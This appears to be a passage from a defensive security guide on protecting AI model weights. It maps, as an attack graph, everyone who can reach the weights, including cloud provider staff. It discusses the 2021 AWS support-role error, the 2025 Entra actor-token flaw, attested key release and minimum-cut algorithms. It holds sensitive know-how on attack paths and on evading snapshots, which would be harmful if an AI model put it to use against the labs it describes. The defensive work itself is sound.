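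A cloud provider runs two permission systems. One covers the customer's users, roles and files, and the customer can export it. The other determines which of the provider's employees can log in to a storage server, change the software that checks policies or remove a disk, and the provider keeps it private. A bucket policy that denies access to everyone blocks requests made through the storage service, but it doesn't stop an engineer who can change the service itself.

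| Principal at the provider | Access it might have | What the customer's export shows |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff | Settings, and sometimes data, during a support case | On AWS, a support role in the customer's account, but not the people behind it |
| Data-centre operators | Disks and running machines | Nothing |
| Internal services | Files and keys they process for the customer | Some service identities, but not who controls their code |
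| Subcontractors | Whatever the provider gives them for support or maintenance | Nothing |
| Identity platform | The ability to issue a sign-in token for any user | The trust relationship, but not who controls the signing keys |

A lab can map only some of the attack paths through Google's service agents. It can find out that an agent reads every bucket in a project and which researchers can run code under it, but not which Google employees can change the agent's software.

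The provider's systems also enforce most of the customer's controls. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists a rule that rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, and another that uses the cloud providers' policy enforcement to keep weights out of unapproved storage. Both rules make a stolen employee credential less useful, but they don't stop someone who can alter the system that enforces them.

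### A support role that could briefly read files

Every AWS account contains a role for AWS Support. AWS says its customer service uses the role for tasks such as investigating billing questions and raising service quotas. AWS writes the role's policy, which customers can read but not edit or detach.

From 23:48 UTC on 21 December 2021 until 08:23 the next morning, that policy also allowed the role to read files in S3. AWS (2021) said it had added the permission by mistake. It also said that nobody had used the permission or could have, because only tightly controlled support systems can assume the role and those systems have no function for reading S3 files.

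CloudGuard, Check Point's permission scanner, rates the faulty version as a critical risk in *Ensure 'AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy' policy does not use 'v20' policy version* and describes it as giving the support team access to all S3 data. Check Point and AWS were describing different edges. The policy as written gave the role an edge to the files, which any customer could confirm from an export. AWS denied that its support staff had an edge to the role's new permission, but customers could not verify this.

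AWS added that its logs record all access to S3 files. A customer could use them to check the claim only if it had already turned on logging of individual reads, and AWS also runs the logging system.

The permission lasted eight hours and 35 minutes, so a daily export could have missed it. That is long enough to copy about 3.9 terabytes at one gigabit per second. The role would also have needed decryption permission to read any files encrypted with a customer-managed key.

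AWS still changes this policy often. Its documentation for the China regions lists 145 permissions added on 8 December 2025 and another 105 on 29 January 2026. A lab should check each new version for permissions that read data or use keys. Service control policies and resource control policies don't restrict the roles that AWS links to its own services, so the graph builder should not let either kind of policy cancel an edge from this role.

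### A token that worked in every company's directory

In July 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Entra ID that did not appear in any customer's configuration, unlike the AWS mistake, which appeared in a policy that customers could read. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes the flaw's discovery.

Microsoft's services use undocumented "actor tokens" to act on behalf of users when they call one another. An old interface to Entra ID failed to check which tenant the tokens came from. Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user, including a Global Administrator, in any other tenant. He thinks Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably out of reach, and he tested the flaw only on tenants he had access to. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and classes the affected software as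 exclusively hosted, meaning customers do not run it themselves.

Conditional Access did not apply to these tokens, and Mollema says no other setting would have protected a tenant. Reading the directory through the old interface left no record. Changes were usually logged, but under the impersonated administrator's name. These entries were unusual only in pairing that administrator with the display name of a Microsoft service, and Mollema published a query that searches for this mismatch.

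At a company set up like the fictional lab, the path to the weights would have been:

any Entra tenant → Microsoft's directory interface → Global Administrator → Entra group → Release → weights

An intruder acting as a Global Administrator could have created an account and added it to the group whose members can assume Release. That would have bypassed the lab's approval rule, which applies only to people who activate their membership in the normal way.

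Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft released a fix three days later. The fix required "no customer action", as Microsoft stated in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own telemetry, but customers had no other evidence of whether anyone had read their directories before July.

The fix removed the edge that started in strangers' tenants. In August, Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from requesting actor tokens for the old interface, in effect reserving them for its internal services, which still had an edge to every tenant. Mollema notes that the tokens last 24 hours, that nobody can revoke them before they expire, and that Microsoft has not disclosed how many services use them. Storm-0558, the intruders who used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023, also relied on a part of the platform that customers could not inspect.

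### What a customer can see or refuse

Providers offer several controls over their own access. Some remove an edge and others only record its use.

| Control | Edge it removes | What it records | Whose word the customer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Access Transparency | None | Google employees' access to the customer's data, with a reason | Google's |
| Google Access Approval | Google employees' access without the customer's consent, with exceptions | Requests and decisions | Google's |
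| Azure Customer Lockbox | Microsoft support engineers' access without the customer's consent, with exceptions | Requests and decisions | Microsoft's |
| AWS Nitro System | Host operators' access to running virtual machines | Nothing | AWS's, plus an outside review of the design |
| Externally held key | Provider employees' access to stored files while the customer withholds the key | Requests for the key | The customer's own log for the requests, the provider's word for what happens after decryption |
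| Attested key release | Host operators' access to the key and the decrypted weights | Each release of the key | The chip maker's |

In the graph, approval works as it does for the lab's own roles:

(control a provider engineer's account AND get the lab's approval) → data

The lab's approvers therefore belong in the graph. Google and Microsoft can both skip the approval request in some emergencies and when they respond to legal demands, so the edge from the provider remains for those cases. It also remains for anyone at the provider who can change the approval system.

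AWS relies more on the design of its machines. It says that Nitro, the hardware and software that runs its virtual machines, gives employees no way to access customers' data on them. A commenter on a November 2025 post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, cited this claim and a review of Nitro's design that AWS commissioned from the security company NCC Group. The review found no gaps that would compromise the claim. The claim is strong evidence against an edge from an ordinary operator to a running training job, but it does not cover the separate systems that store files in S3.

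With an externally held key, the provider's key service must send each request to use the key to a system that the lab controls. An employee who copies disks from a data centre gets only encrypted files, and the lab can cut off access by refusing requests. Google can attach a reason to each request to help the lab decide whether to accept it, but the lab relies on Google for that reason. Once the lab accepts a request, the provider's storage service decrypts the file, and the weights are then in the memory of the provider's machines. The external system also becomes a target, and if it fails, the lab's own training jobs cannot load their checkpoints.

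### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

Confidential computing protects data while a program uses it. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor also signs a statement about the software it is running, a process called attestation. A lab can withhold the key to its weights until it has checked that statement.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a recent design for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The company OPAQUE released it in September 2026 as a developer preview. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on infrastructure they control, but the same check can protect weights from a cloud provider. It works in four steps:

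1. The program that needs the weights asks a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the developer requires it, signs a statement that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
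4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise, it releases nothing.

The developer can later withdraw access, which stops further releases of the key.

In the graph, this replaces the edge from the machine's operator to the weights with a narrower one:

(obtain the encrypted weights AND control software that the lab has approved, on genuine hardware) → weights

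The target set then has to include the broker's administrators and everyone who can approve a new software measurement. If the broker runs on the same provider's ordinary machines, the provider's operators regain a path to the weights through it. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't make it safe, so if the approved program lets its users export files, they can export the weights.

According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration is much less convincing because it runs the broker and the program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works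 as written, but a lab still has to test the machines it plans to use.

The broker trusts any valid signature, so it cannot distinguish a real statement from one signed by an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges them. Data-centre operators are best placed to carry out such attacks. Attested release therefore removes the graph edge from an operator with only software access, but leaves a possible edge from one who can tamper with the hardware.

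### Whether provider employees count as insiders

Habryka's post raised the question of whether Anthropic's security commitments covered these people. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who have standing access, or can request access, to systems that process the weights.

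Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude in ordinary data centres. He wrote that an espionage team at any of them, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights and could extract the weights without much difficulty. The policy would permit this exposure only if the providers' employees counted as insiders, and he and the people he had consulted took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

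Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Another Anthropic staff member said the attack was outside the policy's scope and defended the broader meaning of "insider", arguing that everyone with authorised access forms a natural category because such people are hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. The main concern at this level of capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists, not rival companies.

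Neither Habryka nor the Anthropic employee published a count. Habryka estimated that the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and other readers had assumed 50 to 100. The Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access, and thought that people inside the company would outnumber outsiders who met the definition.

Much of the disagreement was about which people to count. The employee counted those with authorised access to the weights, and admitted not knowing why the policy referred instead to access to the systems that process them. Habryka counted anyone who could access those systems, with or without permission, which is closer to effective transitive access. Even if only authorised people are sophisticated insiders, a provider's unauthorised employees remain in scope, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them.

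The policy's wording favours Habryka's reading. It defines insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees". In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the May 2025 exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That reasoning does not obviously extend to thousands of people at other companies. Anthropic also required its hosting partners to have their own insider-threat protections and access approval controls, which suggests that it saw their staff as a separate risk.

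Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three providers would consider attempting the attack worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought that far too high, since executives would face prison and the company would suffer lasting damage. The commenter who cited Nitro argued that being near a server does not give someone access to its data. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections, and that a paper by Anthropic itself recommends safeguards that most data centres lack.

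Another commenter pointed out that criminals commonly hack an insider and use that person's access. Excluding insiders from the threat model is therefore safe only if outsiders cannot take over their accounts. A graph can assume that employees are honest, and so start no attack paths from them, but still include their accounts as nodes on other people's attack paths.

The employee promised to push for clearer wording. The current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It commits Anthropic to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer defines insiders and does not mention cloud providers' staff. The February 2026 risk report kept the old definition and the exclusion. In that report, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would require more security investment than it had yet made. Anthropic also still listed corporate espionage among the threats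 it defends against, so it remains unclear whether a provider's espionage team is in scope.

For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that developers guard against even malicious insiders with the highest level of access. Anthropic presents this as a goal for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it alone. The recommendations would also let developers that share a credible safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models as well as host them, so such a regime would also affect how a lab treats its providers.

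### Adding the provider to the graph

A lab should give each provider its own node, with edges to everything its systems could open. Each edge needs a written assumption, the evidence for it, the date someone last checked it, and the event that would overturn it. The fictional lab needs four such nodes.

| Node | Edge | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS host operators | Memory of training machines | Operators cannot read a running machine's memory | AWS's design claims and NCC Group's review |
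| AWS storage and key services | Stored weights | Nobody at AWS uses these services to read customers' files | AWS's word |
| Microsoft's Entra ID | Release | Only the lab can change its groups and sign in as its users | Microsoft's word, which the 2025 flaw contradicted until the fix |
| GitHub's token service | Release | GitHub signs tokens only for real jobs | GitHub's word |

The last node is easy to forget, but anyone who controls GitHub's signing key can forge a token for the Release role, however strict its trust policy is.

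These edges need their own label, "assumed". If the lab marked them as possible, its upper bound would include an unknown number of employees at three companies, and the lab would learn little from it about its own staff. The defender can run the search once with all the assumptions in place and once for each assumption that might fail. For the fictional lab, the first search still finds 125 people. Each of the other searches adds a provider node with an unknown number of people behind it.

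The separate searches also show which control would help against which provider. If the lab encrypted the weights before uploading them and released the key only to attested hardware, AWS's storage staff would lose their path. The paths through Entra ID and GitHub would remain if the key broker accepted requests from the Release role, because both services can authenticate someone for that role. To cut those paths, the broker would also have to require something that neither provider can issue, such as an approval signed by two lab employees with keys the lab controls.

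## Counting who can reach the weights and choosing what to remove

The fictional lab's total of 125 includes its own staff but not the cloud providers' employees, whom the graph represents with separately labelled nodes. The lab needs a fixed rule for what it counts so that it can track the total from month to month and judge which permission to remove first.

### People, machines and paths

The most useful measure is the number of distinct people with effective transitive access to the weights. To compute it, the defender gives each person one starting node, with edges to every account that person controls, and checks whether the weights are reachable from there. Starting from each account separately can miss a path that needs two accounts, even when one person controls both.

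As before, the result is a range: certain edges alone give the lower bound, and adding the possible edges gives the upper bound.

Machine identities need a separate total. An attacker can start from a build server as well as from an employee's account, but only the employee can be dishonest, and machines are so numerous that a combined total would obscure the number of people. SpecterOps cites industry estimates of about 20 machine identities for every human one. In the fictional lab, the machine total includes at least the release pipeline, the training jobs and the scheduler. A coding agent that runs under an engineer's login adds one to the machine total only. A departed employee's forgotten account also belongs in the machine total, since an attacker can still use it.

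Adding up group sizes counts some people more than once. The fictional lab has 6 administrators, 5 help-desk staff, 120 engineers who can push code and 40 researchers who can submit jobs, for a total of 171. But the administrators and researchers are all among the 120 engineers, so only 125 different people are in these groups.

Shared accounts cause the opposite error, an undercount. If thirty people can open the vault that holds an on-call password, the on-call account represents thirty people. When it is unclear who knows a shared password, the lower bound should include only people known to have it, and the upper bound should include everyone who could have obtained it.

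The number of attack paths is a poor measure of how many people can reach the weights. SpecterOps illustrates this with cities that all have direct roads to one another. A traveller can visit three such cities in 6 orders, five in 120 and ten in 3,628,800. Ten colleagues who can take over one another's accounts may therefore create millions of paths.

The number of paths can also fall without reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. If the fictional lab reviewed the code of every training job, it would close 40 paths, but the same 40 researchers could still reach the weights through the pipeline. SpecterOps nevertheless lists the total number of attack paths first among its suggested progress measures. That total can show that engineers are removing edges.

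### Authorised people and everyone else

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts disagreed about how far a developer should cut the number of people authorised to access the weights, and some wanted it in the low tens. RAND's example cap of 50 accounts on one rate-limited interface is higher, but none of those accounts can quickly copy the whole file.

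Both numbers refer to authorised access. The fictional lab has authorised only its six administrators to copy the weights, so it already satisfies the experts who wanted a number in the low tens. The other 119 people can reach the weights through rights the lab gave them for other work. Cutting the authorised list from six to three would leave the total at 125, because the three people removed could still push code to the pipeline.

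A lab that reports only how many identities are authorised to access the weights can look much safer than it is. It should also report how many can reach the weights through attack paths, and explain any large gap between the two numbers.

### How exposed real networks are

An attack graph shows how to break into an organisation, so few organisations publish theirs. Most of the available figures come from SpecterOps, which sells software for removing attack paths. SpecterOps (2025) reports in a datasheet that, on average, more than 70% of users in an Active Directory domain have at least one path to Tier Zero, the accounts and systems that control everything else. The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths*, written from SpecterOps' point of view, gives the same average for unprivileged users. It adds that every organisation using the company's paid product had at least one unprivileged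 identity with such a path.

In its 2025 report on attack paths, SpecterOps says that every environment it analysed in 2024 synchronised privileged roles between systems, and that 70% synchronised their most powerful administrator roles. It also says customers often reduced their Tier Zero exposure by more than 30% in the first 30 days.

These are a vendor's figures about its own market, and companies may buy such a product because they already suspect a problem. The figures also concern control of the company directory, not model weights. A lab's percentage for its weights could be much lower if they are well separated from its office network, or high because of a careless pipeline rule even if its directory is in good order.

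Dunagan and colleagues provide an older measurement that does not rely on a vendor's customers. They studied one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines, using records from eight and a half days in March 2007. They randomly sampled 1,000 machines that people had logged in to and calculated how far an intruder could spread from them by using the logins found on each machine. An intruder starting from any one of 981 of these machines could take over more than 1,000 others.

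### Choke points, dominators and minimum cuts

Once a lab knows how many people can reach the weights, it can look for the changes that would lower that number most. Removing a node cuts off only the people who have no other path to the weights, so removing one that appears on many paths may not lower the number much.

A node dominates a person if every path from that person to the weights passes through it. In the fictional lab, the role Release dominates the 74 engineers who are neither administrators nor researchers, because the pipeline is their only route. It does not dominate the 40 researchers, who can also use Train. A defender can rank nodes by the number of people they dominate, which is the number who would lose access if the node were removed. Standard algorithms find all the dominators in a graph in little more time than it takes to read the graph. These algorithms treat each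 edge as usable on its own, so paths that need a combination of rights require a separate check.

Often no single node dominates everyone, and the lab has to remove several edges. A minimum cut is the cheapest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from any starting point to the target. If c(e) is the cost of removing edge e, the task is to

minimise the sum of c(e) over the removed edges, so that no path to the weights remains

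The penalty for removing an edge can reflect staff time, delay or lost convenience. An edge the business needs gets an infinite penalty, so the algorithm never selects it.

Suppose removing one engineer's push rights costs the fictional lab 1 unit, and tightening the rule that lets pipeline jobs use Release costs 10. Release must be able to read the weights, so removing that edge has an infinite cost. The lab can close the pipeline route by removing 120 push rights for 120 units or by changing the rule for 10, so the minimum cut is the rule change. If only eight engineers could push, the minimum cut would be to remove their rights for 8 units.

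An algorithm finds a minimum cut by treating the costs as pipe capacities and calculating the maximum flow from the starting points to the target. That flow always equals the total cost of the minimum cut, and computers can calculate it quickly even for large graphs.

### Learning which removals people will accept

A large organisation has too many edges for anyone to rate by hand how hard each would be to remove. Heat-ray, a system that Dunagan and colleagues built, estimates this difficulty from an administrator's decisions. They wanted to stop an intruder from taking over large numbers of ordinary machines, rather than protect a fixed target, so Heat-ray searches for a sparse cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts.

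Each round has four steps:

1. The program samples the graph and estimates how many shortest paths cross each edge, which it treats as the benefit of removing that edge.
2. It proposes 900 changes, made up of 300 single edges and 600 groups of edges that share a starting point or an end point.
3. An administrator accepts some proposals and rejects others.
4. The program assumes that a rejected edge costs more to remove than the benefit and that an accepted edge costs less. It then estimates the cost of every other edge from 12 features, such as how many accounts and machines connect to each end.

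The test graph had 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges. The first round, which removed administrator rights from only nine groups, reduced the number of dangerous machines in the sample from 981 to 453. Ten rounds reduced it to 41, a fall of 96%. Dunagan and colleagues attribute the first drop to removing these rights from overly large groups, some with thousands of accounts.

The ten rounds took less than three hours and produced 9,000 proposals. Of these, 1,745 met guidelines the researchers had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators. The 96% comes from deleting the corresponding edges in the graph, so it depends on the organisation being able to carry out all the changes and on the graph having no important edges missing.

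Simple rules did worse than Heat-ray with a similar number of proposals. One rule removed administrator rights from groups that combined many members with many machines, which left 503 dangerous machines. Another restricted each powerful account to logging in on one machine and left 776. Using both together left 240, almost six times as many as Heat-ray. Both rules are based on the immediate connections of a group or account, whereas Heat-ray uses the paths that run through it.

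Learning the edge costs helped most in the middle rounds. When the program gave every edge the same cost, the number of dangerous machines left was on average 21% higher in rounds three to eight. In the first two rounds, when the best changes were obvious, it did almost as well as with learned costs.

Ngo (2026) writes in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* that many later models leave out the administrator's decision. Existing models often assume that the graph stays fixed, and they may recommend removing permissions that people need for their work. One of the thesis's models shows the administrator a high-risk path, lets them choose which edge to remove, and then shows them another path. This suits a lab protecting weights, because an administrator who refuses to remove one edge still has to remove another on the same path.

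### Why a limited budget makes the problem hard

A minimum cut may require more changes than a lab can make this month. The lab then wants to cut off as many people as possible with the changes it can make. Zhang, Ward and Nguyen (2024) proved that this version of the problem is NP-hard in *Practical Anytime Algorithms for Judicious Partitioning of Active Directory Attack Graphs*.

The proof relies on people who have more than one route. Suppose every employee can reach the weights through exactly two roles, and the lab can close only ten roles. An employee who loses one role can still use the other, so the lab has to find ten roles that include both routes for as many employees as possible. If each role is a point and each employee is a line between two points, the lab is looking for the ten points with the most lines between them, which is a standard NP-hard problem. If the lab can remove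 only one edge from the attack graph, the problem is easy, because a program can try each edge in turn.

Even cutting every path to the weights with the fewest removals is hard when access can require a combination of rights. Suppose there are many pairs of rights, and holding both rights in any pair gives access to the weights. Removing either right disables the pair, so the lab wants the smallest set of rights that includes at least one from every pair. This is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-hard, and an ordinary minimum-cut algorithm doesn't solve it.

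These results concern the worst case, and a lab can usually make its own problem much smaller. It can first delete from the graph every node that has no path to the weights. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 339 of the 5,997 nodes in a synthetic company network could reach the target. The lab can also group edges by the changes it would actually make. Twenty candidate changes have about a million possible combinations, and a program can test all of them on a graph of a few hundred nodes.

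### What happens when a defender can block only a few edges

Guo, Li and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The defender blocks up to a fixed number of edges. The attacker, who knows which edges are blocked, then starts at a random entry point and takes the shortest remaining path to the domain administrator. Each step has a 5% chance of failure, so a path of x steps succeeds with probability 0.95ˣ.

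Choosing edges to block one at a time, always taking the most useful one next, can miss the best combination, as a small example from Guo and colleagues shows. Three entry points all lead to one node, and two edges lead from that node towards the target. Blocking only one of those two edges gains nothing, because the attacker takes the other. If only two edges can be blocked, the one-at-a-time strategy therefore blocks two entry points and leaves the third open, whereas blocking the two later edges would have stopped every attack.

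On the 5,997-node network, with ten blocked edges and five entry points, the one-at-a-time strategy left the attacker with a 48% average chance of success, compared with 31% for the best choice of ten edges. The strategy did find the best choice when the researchers removed four nodes to make the network almost a tree, where attackers rarely have two routes.

A second paper, *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022), gives different edges different chances of failure and lets the attacker choose the best entry point. It proves that the problem stays NP-hard even if every attack path is short. But most nodes in these networks have only one useful edge leading out, so long stretches of a path have no branches, and the defender never needs to block more than one edge on each stretch. By treating each stretch as a single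 unit, the researchers found the best answer in a tenth of a second or less on all three test networks, the largest of which had 45,780 edges.

| Nodes in the network | Edges blocked | Attacker's success, blocking one at a time | Attacker's success, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,015 | 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 3,015 | 10 | 45% | 32% |
| 5,997 | 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 5,997 | 10 | 50% | 26% |
| 12,001 | 5 | 38% | 37% |
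| 12,001 | 10 | 38% | 12% |

In the largest network, choosing edges one at a time gained nothing from five extra removals, while the best combination of edges cut the attacker's chance of success by two thirds. A team that works down a ranked list of single edges could wrongly conclude that removing more edges won't help, when the problem is which edges it chose.

Guo and colleagues also let the defender block edges at random, so the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome. With a budget of ten, this lowered the attacker's chance of success in the largest network to about 2%. Random blocking makes more sense for monitoring than for permissions, because an attacker who finds a permission missing today can try again tomorrow. A later paper, *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), models some of this persistence by letting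 the attacker try another route after a failed step. The attack ends early only if the defender detects it or no routes remain.

These studies minimise the attacker's chance of success, not the number of people with a path. Making every path one step longer lowers that chance but leaves the number of people unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared a method that lengthens the shortest paths with their own, which tries to cut off as many starting points as possible. They used four synthetic networks, the largest with 30,191 nodes and 347,370 edges. With ten removals, the path-lengthening method cut off 6 to 21 starting points, and theirs cut off 52 to 58.

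Even the better method cut off only 54 of the 4,868 starting points in the largest network, or about 1%. Heat-ray achieved much more, but with well over a thousand changes, many of which covered whole groups of edges. Removing permissions one at a time is slow because, as Zhang and colleagues note, reviewing each removal often takes days or weeks. A lab should therefore look first for a single setting that creates many edges, such as a trust rule or the membership of a large group.

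All these experiments except Heat-ray's used synthetic networks, and Guo and colleagues assumed the failure rates in their two papers. The results are good evidence that some ways of choosing edges work better than others, but they do not predict how far a particular lab's risk would fall.

### Taking the fictional lab from 125 people to none

The fictional lab is considering four changes, each scored separately against the starting total. Reviewing pipeline changes would remove 74 people, and giving the administrators cloud-only accounts would remove at most the five help-desk staff. Reviewing job code or extending two-party approval would remove nobody, because everyone affected could still use the pipeline. All four changes, made in the right order, bring the total to zero, but a lab that discarded the two that remove nobody on their own would never get below 46, the 40 researchers and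 the 6 administrators.

| Change | People who can still reach the weights alone | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 120 engineers and 5 help-desk staff |
| Administrator review of pipeline changes | 51 | 40 researchers, 5 help-desk staff and 6 administrators |
| Reviewed job code | 11 | 5 help-desk staff and 6 administrators |
| Cloud-only administrator accounts | 6 | 6 administrators |
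| Two-party approval of administrators' actions | 0 | Nobody |

The lab rewrites the trust policy of Release so that it accepts jobs only from a protected environment, where an administrator other than the author must approve each job. The 74 engineers whose only route to the weights was the pipeline lose their access. The 40 researchers, none of whom is an administrator, can still submit training jobs. The help desk can still take over two administrators' accounts. The administrators also keep a path, because all six own the lab's GitHub organisation and any of them can switch the review off.

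An administrator must now review the code of each training job that can read the weights, and the scheduler runs only code signed by the build system. This removes the 40 researchers from the count of people who can reach the weights. It also requires the most work of any change, because six administrators must review code from all 40 researchers. To reduce that work, the lab moves small experiments to identities that cannot read the weights.

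**Administrator accounts.** Each administrator gets a separate cloud-only account and a dedicated computer for all work on AWS, GitHub and the scheduler. The five help desk staff can then no longer get in by resetting an administrator's office password, so they drop out of the count of people who can reach the weights.

**Two-party approval.** The lab extends the approval rule for Release so that an administrator also needs a colleague's approval to change the review rules on GitHub or the signature check in the scheduler.

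An administrator could still take over an engineer's account, propose a change as the engineer and approve it as themselves. To prevent this, the lab has engineers sign each change with a physical key that takes two administrators to replace. Approvers must also touch their own key for every approval, which prevents one administrator from approving a request through a colleague's computer. Without the touch requirement, the lab could report the count only as a range of 0 to 6.

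### Counting pairs

Nobody can take the weights alone, so the next step is to count the pairs of people who could take them together. Based on the approval rule for Release, there appear to be 15, which is every possible pair of administrators.

But the review of pipeline changes needs only one administrator. Any engineer can write a change that copies the weights, and any administrator other than the author can approve it. The pairs that can do this are all the pairs among the 120 engineers, minus those with no administrator. If C(n,2) = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 is the number of pairs among n people, that makes:

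C(120,2) − C(114,2) = 7,140 − 6,441 = 699

These are the 684 pairs of an administrator and another engineer, plus the 15 pairs of administrators. Pairs that use a training job are already included, because the researchers are among the 120 engineers and an administrator must review their code. Letting researchers review one another's job code to save the administrators' time would add C(40,2) = 780 pairs and more than double the total.

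The pair count applies to outside attackers as well as dishonest staff. An attacker who has taken over one administrator's account and can sign as an engineer can do what a dishonest pair could. The graph has no edge for an honest reviewer missing a malicious change, so the count leaves out cases where an engineer hides one well enough that a hurried administrator approves it.

The lab can reduce the number of pairs by limiting who may propose changes. If the 74 engineers who are neither administrators nor researchers lost their push rights to the release repository, 255 pairs would remain. Of these, 240 (40 × 6) pair a researcher with an administrator, and 15 pair two administrators. Requiring two administrators to agree to every change, whoever wrote it, would leave only those 15. But it would also double the six administrators' review work, and reviewers miss more when they are tired.

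## Keeping the graph current as infrastructure and permissions change

The fictional lab's count of zero paths reflects its configuration at the time of the last export. A new role, an edited trust policy or a new group member can open a path an hour later, and the graph will still show zero.

### Why a graph goes out of date

Ordinary work changes permissions constantly. Ngo describes how company directories drift from a safe design: administrators under pressure grant more than a task needs, old permissions remain after they are needed, and people with two jobs accumulate the permissions of both. When administrators sign in to ordinary computers, they also add edges to the graph without anyone granting a permission. Cloud resources can change even faster, since a lab may create a training cluster with its own identity and delete it a few hours later.

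An old graph can also show access that has ended. If a grant has an end date, the graph builder can store the date on the edge and remove the edge when the date passes.

Cloud services also take time to apply a change. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives a typical delay of two minutes for a policy edit. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes and can take hours, and removing someone generally takes longer than adding them. AWS's key management service usually applies changes within seconds but sometimes takes several minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*. An attacker could steal a full checkpoint during a delay of hours, so after revoking a right, a defender should keep its edge in the graph as a possible one until the delay has passed and a test request fails.

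### What a scheduled snapshot misses

The simplest way to refresh a graph is to export everything again on a schedule. SpecterOps recommends collecting the structure of Active Directory once a day, and sign-in sessions and local groups every three to six hours.

If a grant lasts d hours, starts at a random time, and the lab takes a snapshot every T hours, the chance that the grant appears in a snapshot is

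min(1, d ÷ T)

| Access | Daily snapshot | Every six hours | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour grant | 4% | 17% | 100% |
| Three-hour training cluster | 13% | 50% | 100% |
| AWS's faulty support policy of 2021 (8 hours 35 minutes) | 36% | 100% | 100% |

Repeated snapshots improve the chance of catching a recurring temporary grant only if the timing of the grants or the snapshots varies. A one-hour grant made at a random time each day has a 72% chance of appearing in at least one of 30 daily snapshots, but one made at 2 p.m. every day never appears in a midnight snapshot. An insider who knows the snapshot schedule can avoid it, so the lab can take snapshots at unpredictable times to prevent this.

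Snapshots eventually capture any permanent change, but daily snapshots take an average of 12 hours to do so. In that time, a thief could download the 140-gigabyte working copy about 38 times.

The formula treats a snapshot as instantaneous, but SpecterOps' *SharpHound Collection FAQ* says a collection can take minutes to hours. An engineer might move a permission from role X to role Y during the collection. If the collector reads Y before the move and X after it, the export shows the permission on neither role.

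Eligible access is easier to catch, because the eligibility stays in the configuration whether or not anyone is using the role.

### Following changes as they happen

A lab can shorten the delay by updating the graph whenever a cloud service reports a change. AWS CloudTrail logs requests to AWS services, including those that edit policies. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says CloudTrail delivers events after about five minutes on average, but this time isn't guaranteed. AWS Config records changes to each resource's settings. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says Config usually records them right after detecting them, but only on a best-effort basis.

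Config also has a daily mode, which records a resource's latest state only if it differs from the previous record. AWS compared the two modes in an environment with many short-lived tasks. Continuous recording produced 2,954 records a day and daily recording produced 440. At AWS's quoted prices of $0.003 for a continuous record and $0.012 for a daily one, continuous recording cost $8.86 a day and daily recording cost $5.28. Daily recording saved $3.58 a day but lost records that matter for protecting weights, including both records for encryption keys and all ten for Lambda functions, which are small programs that run under their own roles.

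Google Cloud's Asset Inventory offers feeds that send a message when a chosen type of resource or policy changes, but a feed on one project doesn't cover changes in other projects. Microsoft's directory interface supports change queries, which return the users, groups and applications that have changed since the previous query. If the queries run every ten minutes, they can miss the details of a group membership that lasted only five minutes.

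CloudTrail has a similar gap if the lab sets up its trail (the setting that delivers logs to storage) for a single region. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* recommends trails that cover all enabled regions. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* explains that the log files are not an ordered record of requests, so events can also arrive out of order. If a program processes the grant and removal of a right in the wrong order, it will leave a false edge in the graph when the removal came last, or delete a real edge when the grant came last.

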